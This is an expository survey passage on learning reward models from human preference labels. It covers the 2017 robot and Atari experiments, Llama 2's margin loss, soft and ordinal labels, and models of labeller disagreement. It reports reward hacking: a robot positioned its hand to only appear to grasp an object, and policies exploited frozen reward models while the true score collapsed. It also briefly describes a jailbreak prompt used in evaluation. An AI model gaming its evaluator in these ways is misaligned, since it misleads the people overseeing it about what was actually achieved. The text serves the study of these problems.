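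Other recent work focuses on which clips are available to compare. *PB²* (2025) reports that the models in a reward ensemble quickly become alike, and trains a varied population of policies so that labellers see clips that are easier to tell apart. *UBP2* (2026) keeps the ensemble but searches all stored behaviour for pairs that combine uncertainty with high predicted preference. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs was only modestly better than choosing at random, and the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered much more.

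### How well the policies did

For comparison, the 2017 team also trained policies on synthetic labels, which a program produced by always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 labels did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. Policies trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained with the true reward.

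The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. On seven games, 5,500 human labels usually gave results similar to or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and often did about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. In BeamRider and Pong, policies trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched those trained on the game's score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, policies trained on synthetic labels improved a great deal but never reached that level.

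Each curve for human labels comes from a single run, whereas the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, so a difference on any one task may be due to chance. For lack of time, one of the authors labelled the comparisons for two of the robot tasks.

The clearest failure with human labels was Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its tiles. The policy never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are hard to judge, and Ibarz and colleagues found some support for this. Over 25 steps, a reward model fitted to synthetic labels picked up fine distinctions, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two, but a model fitted to human labels missed them. Over 1,000 steps, both models followed the game score well.

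The method was meant for goals that have no programmed reward, and for such goals the researchers did the labelling themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a reward function its researchers spent two hours writing by hand also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one.

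### Labels that improved on the score

On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, training on human labels clearly worked better than training on synthetic ones, even when measured by the task's own reward. Contractors were told to prefer the robot that was standing upright, and to compare speed only if both or neither were upright. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

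In the racing game Enduro, the player scores by passing other cars, which a policy exploring at random hardly ever does. Synthetic labels helped little because they follow the score. Human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the policy could start learning before it could overtake. The policy trained on human labels ended up with a higher score than the same learning algorithm trained directly on the score, although another standard algorithm did about equally well.

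On Ant and Enduro, the labellers gave credit for steps on the way to a goal, which researchers call reward shaping. Their labels departed from the programmed reward for the clip, and the policy earned more of that reward by following the labels, not by departing from them. On Ant, the researchers had written this departure from the programmed reward into the labellers' instructions. On Enduro, they gave contractors only the goal of passing as many cars as possible and not getting passed, so the contractors seem to have applied their own sense of what leads to success.

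Human insight cannot explain the result with 1,400 synthetic labels, because those labels were based only on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitted reward function assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. Some of the shaping may therefore come from the fitting procedure.

Labellers can also shape a reward badly. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The labeller in Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge the labeller penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. Random labelling errors account for part of the poor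 result in Montezuma's Revenge, but in all three games the labeller also consistently preferred behaviour that led away from a high score.

Whether such a preference is an error depends on what the labeller wants. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers labelled clips of robots with the programmed return displayed above each clip. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the movement in the other looked clumsy or indirect. If the goal is a robot that moves well, the programmed reward is less accurate than these preferences.

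### Correct labels and a bad Pong player

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The labels were synthetic, so they all agreed with the true reward. An untrained policy loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably gave the reward model much more information about losing than about scoring. Leike and colleagues explain that once feedback stops, the policy keeps reaching situations that no label covers, and the reward model may rate them too highly.

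This policy departed from its labeller's preferences and became worse as a result. The labeller would have preferred a clip with a scored point to a clip of a rally, so continued labelling would have exposed the mistake as soon as rallies appeared in the clips.

More labels do not remove the problem if the reward model then stays fixed. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from their most successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse than the originals, and the predicted reward rose as the game score collapsed. The researchers found persistent exploitation of this kind only with frozen reward models.

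Fresh labels help only if the labeller can see what has gone wrong. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help labellers judge depth.

### What has changed since 2017

The basic design is still in use. According to *PrefMoE* (2026), the most common reward model in the field is a network that scores each moment separately. *PrefMoE*'s labels still take the values 0, 1 and 0.5. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) fits the same kind of model to clips of 50 steps. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), a simulated labeller can skip a question or declare a tie, much as the contractors could.

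Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) object in *PAWS* that labellers judge whole clips, but the policy learns from the reward of each moment, which the labels determine poorly. Their method updates the policy on whole segments, and it outperformed existing methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion.

Researchers have also questioned the assumption of a single error rate for all pairs. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that answers are unreliable both when two items are almost identical and when they have nothing in common, and vary the assumed reliability accordingly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, an answer is uncertain only when the reward gap is small, so two very different clips with a large reward gap would count as an easy comparison. One baseline in *PrefMoE* filters out labels that an ensemble marks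 as untrustworthy. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* drops the assumption that there is one set of preferences to learn, and tests its method on many simulated users with 16 or 28 per cent of the labels altered.

The labeller is often no longer a person. *MAPL* (2026) describes a shift towards language models and vision-language models, which can compare clips or written records of a robot's movements at little cost. These models also sometimes give undecided answers. *PRIMT* (2025) counts their correct, incorrect and undecided answers separately, and reduces the number of undecided ones by generating varied examples of behaviour at the start of training, when a robot's own clips are hardest to tell apart.

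## Labels with a stated confidence: the 2020 summaries and Llama 2

The contractors in 2017 could declare a tie or press "can't tell", but they could not record a slight preference. In OpenAI's later *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss afterwards. They then compared the summaries and marked how confident they were in their choice on a nine-point scale. The team published 64,832 of these comparisons.

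The reward model's loss was the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which did not use these confidence marks, so a labeller's doubt could affect the policy only through conflicting labels. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.05), so training could turn even a small gap in reward into near-certain behaviour.

The researchers used the marks to control quality. For each labeller, they found the confidence level above which they expected that person's labels to match their own 80 per cent of the time. They then compared reward models on a validation set containing only labels above these levels. Setting a separate level for each person makes sense, because a cautious labeller's seven may mean as much as a bold labeller's nine.

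### How far people agreed

On one set of summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time (±2 points), about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent, ±4 points). These figures leave out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. Agreement fell to about 65 per cent for the hardest comparisons and the least proficient labellers. It rose to about 95 per cent where the researchers had discussed the comparisons, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from things one of them had overlooked or weighed differently. Some of the increase may also have come from one colleague giving way to another.

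In the training data, labellers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time. Where enough comparisons had several labels, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

Random error alone could produce a gain of about this size. Suppose every labeller and researcher independently picks the better summary 83 per cent of the time. Any two of them will then agree 72 per cent of the time, and the majority of three labellers will agree with a researcher 78 per cent of the time. The calculation cannot rule out errors that labellers and researchers share, because a shared error counts as agreement.

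Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one label for most comparisons, to cover more of them. On the same assumptions, this was a sensible use of labour, because the majority of three labels on one pair provides about 0.61 bits of information about which summary is better, whereas single labels on three pairs provide 1.03 bits in total.

### Keeping or dropping the unsure labels

Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model became less accurate when they trained it without the low-confidence labels, although those labels improved it less than high-confidence ones did. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the others did not help either. The researchers give no figures for these tests, but the benefit of keeping the weaker labels was probably small, since even doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 per cent.

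A label that is right 60 per cent of the time carries about 0.03 bits of information, compared with 0.28 bits for one that is right 80 per cent of the time. Ten unsure labels therefore carry roughly as much information as one confident label. Each unsure label adds little, but the developers have already paid for it.

Dropping unsure labels also changes the reward gaps. Suppose labellers judge 100 similar pairs, 40 of them confidently. They choose the longer summary in 36 of the confident cases and 33 of the 60 unsure ones. All the labels give a 69 per cent preference for the longer summary and a reward gap of 0.80, but the confident labels alone give 90 per cent and 2.20. The larger gap is more accurate if the unsure choices were hasty mistakes. If labellers were unsure because the summaries were close in quality, the larger gap overstates the preference, and a small β will magnify the error.

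In some studies from 2025, however, ambiguous labels, or labels that marked two options as equal, led to worse control or to higher regret (the reward lost by not making the best choice). Differences in the data can explain much of this contrast. With tens of thousands of comparisons, random mistakes largely cancel out. In a control task with a few hundred labels, each misleading label matters more, and asking about an ambiguous pair uses up a question that could have been asked about a clearer one.

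An unsure labeller using the nine-point scale could still lean towards one summary, so the label contained some information about their order. An "equal" label contains none, and if the developers record it as half a vote for each side, it pulls the two rewards together. This is correct if the options are equally good, but wrong if the labeller could not see the difference or did not know enough to judge it. In that case, collecting more labels of the same kind only strengthens the pull.

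### Llama 2: four grades and a margin

Meta went further than OpenAI and put the labellers' grades into the loss. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of openly released language models whose chat versions Meta trained with more than 1.4 million of its own comparisons. Labellers wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". These grades mostly describe how much better the answer is, whereas OpenAI's scale recorded how sure the labeller was. The two can differ, because a person can be quite sure that an answer is only slightly better. The lowest grade mixes them, since it covers labellers who see hardly any difference and labellers who cannot judge.

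For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, the loss became

loss = −log σ(r(c) − r(d) − m)

where the margin m depends on the grade. A larger margin means that the chosen answer must score further ahead before the loss becomes small. Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins on the reward model for helpfulness and measured how often it scored the labeller's choice higher.

| Grade | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy without margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
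|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Both margins helped most on pairs whose answers differed most. On pairs with the most similar answers, the large margin lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and the small one raised it by 0.5. Touvron and colleagues conclude that the large margin harms performance on similar answers, but they report no error bars, and a difference of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance. They accept some weakness on similar answers because they consider accuracy on clearly different answers the most important for improving the chat model.

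The margin raises the loss on confident labels but does not lower it on unsure ones. At the lowest grade m is zero, so an unsure label has the same loss as a label with no grade. As the chat model improved, labellers increasingly had to choose between two good answers, and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply from batch to batch.

Accuracy measures only the order of the scores. Touvron and colleagues also plotted the scores themselves and found that the margin had pushed them towards two extremes, with the large margin having the stronger effect. This follows from the loss. If 60 of 100 labellers call A significantly better than B, and the other 40 call B significantly better than A, the loss without a margin is lowest when A scores 0.41 above B. With a margin of 3 on every label, it is lowest at a gap of 2.32, which corresponds to a 91 per cent preference for A under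 the Bradley–Terry model. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the scores, and suggest more work on calibration.

Meta left the margin out when it trained the reward model for Llama 3, because the benefit shrank as the dataset grew. One likely reason is that a large dataset already shows how strongly labellers prefer one kind of answer to another. If they prefer A to B 95 times in 100, and C to D 60 times in 100, a reward model trained without the margin will still learn a larger gap between A and B than between C and D.

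### One "slightly better" pair

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the margin with several other ways to use a grade, including soft labels and the paper's own ordinal model, which treats the grades as ordered categories. To see how these methods differ, suppose a labeller marks answer A "slightly better" than answer B, and let g be the reward gap in A's favour.

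With Llama 2's large margin, the loss for this label is −log σ(g − 1). Like the plain loss, it keeps falling as g grows, so the label sets no target for the gap. The margin only delays the weakening of the gradient as the gap grows, so that the gradient at a gap of 1 is as large as a plain label's at a gap of 0.

A soft label replaces the choice with a probability. Afsharrad and colleagues give the example of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades, from strongest to weakest. "Slightly better" then becomes 0.75, and the loss is

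−0.75 log σ(g) − 0.25 log(1 − σ(g))

This is the average loss if 75 of 100 labellers had chosen A. It is lowest when the gap g is log 3, or about 1.10, so training on this label reduces any larger gap.

An ordinal model divides the possible gaps into intervals, one for each grade. Take thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with their mirror images on the negative side. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 then counts as "about equal", and one between 0.5 and 1.5 as "slightly better". As in Thurstone's model, the difference that a labeller perceives varies around the true gap, so the probability of the grade "slightly better" is

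σ(1.5 − g) − σ(0.5 − g)

This is greatest at g = 1, the middle of the interval. These thresholds are only an illustration. In a real model, training fits them together with the rewards.

Suppose 100 people label the same pair, and 60 mark A slightly better while 40 mark B slightly better. The last column of the table gives the probability that a fully trained policy writes A at β = 0.1, if the reference policy writes both answers equally often.

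| Method | Best gap for one label | Gap fitted to the 60/40 split | Policy's share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label | no limit | 0.41 | 98.3% |
| Margin of 1/3 | no limit | 0.48 | 99.2% |
| Margin of 1 | no limit | 0.73 | 99.9% |
| Soft label of 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 88% |
| Ordinal, thresholds as above | 1.00 | 0.23 | 91% |

Only the plain label gives a gap that reproduces the split. The margins widen the gap, although every labeller said the difference was slight. Soft labels shrink it because they count the doubt twice. The 40 dissenting labels already reflect the uncertainty, and the method also lowers every label to 75 per cent, which brings the average down to 55 per cent. The same thing can happen when each pair has only one label, because a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once.

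The ordinal model also fits a smaller gap than the plain label does, but here the reason is that nobody used a stronger grade, which under this model is evidence that the two answers are close. If the developers want the rewards to reflect how much better an answer is, the smaller gap may be more accurate.

The values behind margins and soft labels are guesses. The instruction to mark an answer "slightly better" doesn't imply that 75 per cent of people would agree. Developers could instead measure how often labels of each grade match the choices of a trusted group, much as Stiennon and colleagues did for their confidence levels. An ordinal model avoids the guess by learning the thresholds from the labels.

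### Soft labels from a model's own confidence

Soft labels can also come from the votes of several labellers or from a language model acting as judge. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) used Google's PaLM 2-L as the judge. The researchers asked it which of two outputs was better and turned the probabilities of its two possible answers into a label such as 0.7. They averaged over both orders of presentation because such judges tend to favour the output in a particular position.

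The study compares two ways of using these labels in direct preference optimisation (DPO). The existing method, conservative DPO, puts the soft label into the loss as a target probability, as in the worked example. The study argues that this wastes effort on pairs with labels near 0.5, where either answer would do but the loss still forces the policy to balance them.

The alternative multiplies the policy's implied reward gap by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label. At the start of training, a label of 0.75 has half the effect of a plain label, and a label of 0.5 has none. The name comes from the derivation, which replaces each answer's probability with a weighted geometric average of the two answers' probabilities. Unsure labels stay in the data with less influence, which fits the finding of Stiennon and colleagues that they are worth less but still worth having. Unlike conservative DPO, the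 method sets no target for the gap, so a single label of 0.75 keeps widening it for as long as training continues.

The difference was largest on a set of plans for everyday tasks, where many labels had only moderate confidence. A judge preferred the policy's plan to one written by GPT-4 in 66 per cent of cases after plain DPO, 36 per cent after conservative DPO and 72 per cent after the geometric method. On Reddit summaries, compared with those of PaLM 2-L, the corresponding rates were 16.9, 17.2 and 19.3 per cent. Adding soft targets to identity preference optimisation, the method with a finite target for each label, improved results on some datasets and worsened them on others.

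Conservative DPO predicted the judge's preferences best of the three DPO methods, even though its policy wrote the plans that the judge liked least. Plain DPO's accuracy fell from 94 per cent on familiar kinds of pairs to between 62 and 66 per cent on pairs that included answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

The study bases its explanation on a small simulation with 100 possible actions. The training data, which also served as the reference policy, had a peak among actions with low rewards. Conservative DPO learned the rewards accurately, but they were not large enough to outweigh the high probability the reference policy gave those actions, so the most probable action was still a poor one. Plain DPO and the geometric method moved the policy towards better actions. In the language experiments, the policies always wrote the most probable next word, so the output depended on which word that was and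 hardly at all on how well the other probabilities matched the labels.

The soft labels may still have been accurate. If the reference policy strongly favours the worse response, an accurate gap can be too small to reverse that preference, and an exaggerated gap happens to compensate. In principle, a smaller β would have a similar effect with accurate gaps. The same instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L supplied the labels and judged the results, so a higher win rate means that the policy learned to produce responses that model rates highly, and is only weak evidence of what people would prefer.

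### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues tested their ordinal model on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two sets of comparisons that people graded from −3 to 3, with 0 for answers about equal in quality. They trained reward models from three language models of seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows average scores on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. The "scaled" method multiplies the plain loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade.

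| Training data and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

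The ordinal figures are for the version with mirrored thresholds, which did best overall. It came first in three of the six rows and had the highest average, 78.5 per cent against 76.8 for the scaled loss. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, it came first in four of six rows. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The ordinal model was clearly better at predicting the grade itself. On 448 held-out pairs it gave the exact grade 30 per cent of the time and came within one grade 73 per cent of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to finished reward models that had been trained with a margin, a scaled loss or soft labels. The best of these reached 16 and 49 per cent on the same two measures. Thresholds added after training could not recover information about the size of the difference that the reward models had not learned.

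Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their model ranked 282 benchmark pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model, and that the average gap in favour of the worse answer in those cases was 0.50 instead of 3.83. The smaller number of mistakes is good evidence for the method, but their smaller size is harder to interpret, because dividing all the rewards by ten would make every mistake ten times smaller without correcting any of them.

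The ordinal model needs a restriction on its scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if it places every training pair in the right interval, stretching the rewards and the thresholds together always lowers the loss, so they add a penalty on large thresholds. The plain model had no such penalty. Afsharrad and colleagues also made eight passes over the data by default, while Touvron and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues made one, and the extra passes give unrestricted reward gaps more time to grow.

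### Altered grades

To test how bad labels affect the ordinal model, the researchers either moved HelpSteer2 grades up or down by one step or replaced them with grades drawn at random from all seven. The scores are again RewardBench averages, for the Llama model.

| Share of labels altered | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
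| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving the grades by one step did little harm, even when it affected every label. This is partly because one step can turn "slightly better" into "about equal" or "better", but can never reverse the preference. The scores also don't fall steadily as more labels are moved, and the model with every label moved scored highest. Differences of two or three points between single runs may therefore be chance, including some of those between the methods in the previous table.

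Random replacement is more damaging because it reverses a preference three times in seven. Replacing half the labels reversed about a fifth of the clear preferences and lowered the score by 8.6 points. With a quarter of the labels replaced, the model matched the clean model on RM-Bench, where the scores were 65.5 and 65.4 per cent, but lost 3.9 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe its performance as matching the clean model.

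They tested only their own method this way, so the experiment cannot show that ordinal models resist bad labels better than margins or soft labels do. They also didn't test systematic error. The researchers call the one-step changes "systematic shift noise", but they chose the direction of each change at random, so the changes largely cancelled out. If labellers always graded long answers one step too high, the errors would not cancel out, and the model would probably learn to reward length.

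### A spread of ratings for each answer

These methods all give each answer a single number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. For each pair, the model predicts the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer, and training raises that probability. Each answer therefore has its own spread, as in Thurstone's model but not in the Bradley–Terry model. A wide spread means the model is uncertain about the answer, and two peaks could represent two groups of labellers with opposite views.

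The method averaged 74.2 per cent over four benchmarks with a base model of 32 billion parameters. A Bradley–Terry reward model of 27 billion parameters scored 68.6 per cent, but it started from a different language model, so the rating method may not explain the whole difference.

The labels in this case record only which answer was preferred, without grades, and they do not determine the spread of the ratings. Suppose B is always rated 5. A wins 60 per cent of the time if it is rated 9 with a probability of 60 per cent and 1 otherwise, but also if it is rated 6 with a probability of 60 per cent and 4 otherwise. The labels for this pair would look the same, although people may be deeply divided about A in the first case and rate the two answers almost equally in the second. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* partly addresses this by adding judgements of each answer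 on its own as good, normal or bad, which tie the ratings to an absolute scale.

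## When labellers disagree with one another

A student asks an admissions assistant for help applying to university. Answer A focuses on essays and interviews, and answer B explains the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 100 students compare the answers. Sixty come from well-off families and mildly prefer A. The other 40 strongly prefer B, because they could not afford to study without the grant. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a similar case to show what a reward model misses when labellers have different needs.

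If a mild preference counts as 1 point and a strong one as 5, A is worse than B for the average student by 1.4 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5). If the 60 who prefer A felt strongly and the 40 who prefer B felt mildly, A would be better by 2.6 points. The labels are the same in both cases, so the reward model fits the same reward gap of 0.41 in A's favour, and at β = 0.1 the policy writes A 98.3 per cent of the time. Grades such as those in Llama 2 could record some of the difference, but only if "significantly better" means about the same to everyone who uses it.

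Siththaranjan and colleagues call the students' income "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Other examples are the labeller's mood and the instructions they received.

### What the fitted score adds up

The larger group wins when there are only two answers, but with more answers the result also depends on what else the labellers compared. If we add an answer C, about student loans, the 60 well-off students rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

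| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The average in the last column is the answer's Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by this average if labellers compare all pairs equally often and each answer can receive any reward. At the minimum of the loss, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so the answer with the higher average must have the higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equality back to Zermelo's work on chess.

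In this example, B's reward is 0.31 higher than A's, although 60 per cent of the students prefer A to B. If the reference policy writes all three answers equally often, the policy at β = 0.1 writes B 95.5 per cent of the time. If the data had not included C, which nobody prefers to B, the policy would have written A 98.3 per cent of the time.

The reversal happens because a Borda count measures strength of feeling indirectly. An answer's count is the share of other answers that a person ranks below it, averaged over people. The poorer students rank C between B and A, so their preference for B over A counts for more than it did without C. The size of this increase depends on which answers the developers happened to include.

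Developers often get these answers by sampling from a language model, which tends to write the same answer in many slightly different forms. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates can change the rewards of unrelated answers. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone must first decide which answers count as similar. Another common practice is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The fit then becomes a different voting rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests and B wins one, so A comes first again.

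A Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that people love or hate. This protected the poorer students here, but Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that a Borda count rewards blandness. It also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 well-off students falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would become 60 per cent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, and A would win.

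The fitted rewards rank answers by their average value to people if people's departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this ranking in general from comparisons alone. They also doubt that strong feelings should always count for more, since a system that caters to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

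### Helpful labels mixed with harmless ones

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards. One version uses a normal curve with a mean and standard deviation, and the other gives a probability to each of a set of fixed values. An answer that people disagree on should get a wide distribution, as with the rating model in the previous section.

The researchers first checked this on artificial data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its number. Above 0.8, half the people valued an option at twice its number and half at nothing, so its average value still equalled its number. An ordinary reward model followed the Borda count, which ranks option 0.9 level with option 0.4, and so gave low scores to the divisive options. The distributional models gave those options a wide spread of values.

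The researchers ran a more realistic test with HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons. In half of the comparisons, labellers had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The combined data given to the reward model did not show which instruction applied. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a harmful answer despite a system's safety training, such as a request for an encyclopedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one, and how often its scores matched labellers' judgements of helpfulness on other prompts.

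| Reward model | Labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, low estimate | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, low estimate | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

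Ranking answers by a distributional model's mean worked less well than ranking them by the ordinary score. The improvement came from ranking them by the reward that each had only a 1 per cent chance of falling below. This penalises answers that are good under one instruction and bad under the other. It lowered agreement on helpfulness by about two points compared with the ordinary model.

The mixture was also detectable in the models' estimates. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in reward came from differences between the answers' mean rewards, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the normal-curve model, the share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. For the other version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. However, a low share can occur without disagreement between labellers. Labellers who waver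 also lower it, and the conflict here was between two sets of instructions, so a single labeller who followed each in turn could have produced the same result.

Both versions also treat the rewards of two answers as independent, so they can represent that students differ about A and about B, but not that the students who value B most value A least.

### Why pairs cannot fix the spread

The normal-curve model has a deeper problem, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set out to solve. Write r for an answer's mean reward and s for its spread. As in Thurstone's model, the probability of preferring A to B is

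P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Suppose the means are 1.27 apart and the spreads are 3 and 4. The square root is 5, the fraction is 0.254, and the probability is 60 per cent. Now divide the means and spreads by ten. The gap is 0.127, the square root is 0.5, and the probability is still 60 per cent.

Multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number doesn't change any of the probabilities, so comparisons can't determine that number, however many are collected. A spread of 3 may therefore reflect strong disagreement or almost none. The scale of the means is also undetermined, so if the policy maximises the mean reward, the effective strength of the KL penalty depends on a scale that the labels don't determine. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this only by assuming the same fixed amount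 of variation for every answer.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with judgements of single answers. They choose two quality thresholds, t₁ and t₂, and record whether each answer clears them, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. If an answer clears threshold k with probability q(k), then

q(k) = Φ((r − t(k)) / s)

Let z(k) be the point on the standard normal curve with a share q(k) below it. The two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns, and their solution is

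s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = t₁ + s z₁

If the thresholds are at −1 and 1, an answer that clears the lower one 84 per cent of the time and the upper one 16 per cent has z-values of 1 and −1, so its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. An answer that clears them 69 and 31 per cent of the time has z-values of 0.5 and −0.5, so its mean is also 0 but its spread is 2. Direct comparisons between the two answers would split evenly and would not show that the second is more divisive.

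In a simulation with known means and spreads, the researchers recovered both using the two thresholds. Preference datasets often lack such judgements of single answers, so for the real data the researchers generated them with models. They scored each answer with either Skywork, an existing reward model, or one of two DeepSeek language models, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

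This substitution weakens the claim to have measured disagreement. The equations require the share of people who would find an answer good enough, but each answer gets one verdict from one model. If similar answers receive different verdicts, the fitted spread will be wide, even if people agree about every answer.

### Soft labels, majority labels and spreads

Fang and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ones on four datasets with several votes per pair. MultiPref combines votes from ordinary and expert workers, and HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 are the graded comparisons from the previous section. In PersonalLLM the votes come from ten reward models, so it contains no disagreement between people. The researchers counted a vote for a tie as half a vote for each answer and discarded pairs whose votes split evenly, which removed the clearest cases of disagreement.

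The simpler methods were a Bradley–Terry model trained on the share of votes as a soft label, the same model trained on the majority's choice, and a normal-curve (Gaussian) model without thresholds. The table shows RewardBench results for a one-billion-parameter base model, with thresholds taken from Skywork. Brackets show the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50 per cent would give 0.25.

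| Training data | Soft label | Majority label | Gaussian | Gaussian with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% (0.264) | 58.6% (0.310) | 48.1% (0.264) | 67.0% (0.216) |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% (0.204) | 73.5% (0.198) | 68.7% (0.219) | 74.9% (0.200) |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% (0.222) | 64.8% (0.252) | 65.7% (0.237) | 71.6% (0.205) |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% (0.239) | 68.6% (0.270) | 70.6% (0.236) | 71.7% (0.210) |

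Soft labels gave better Brier scores than majority labels on three of the four datasets but higher accuracy on only two, as one would expect if majority labels make a model overconfident. A spread without thresholds brought no consistent benefit at this size. With eight billion parameters, the plain Gaussian model beat both Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets with results at that size. On HelpSteer2 it also beat two of the three versions with thresholds.

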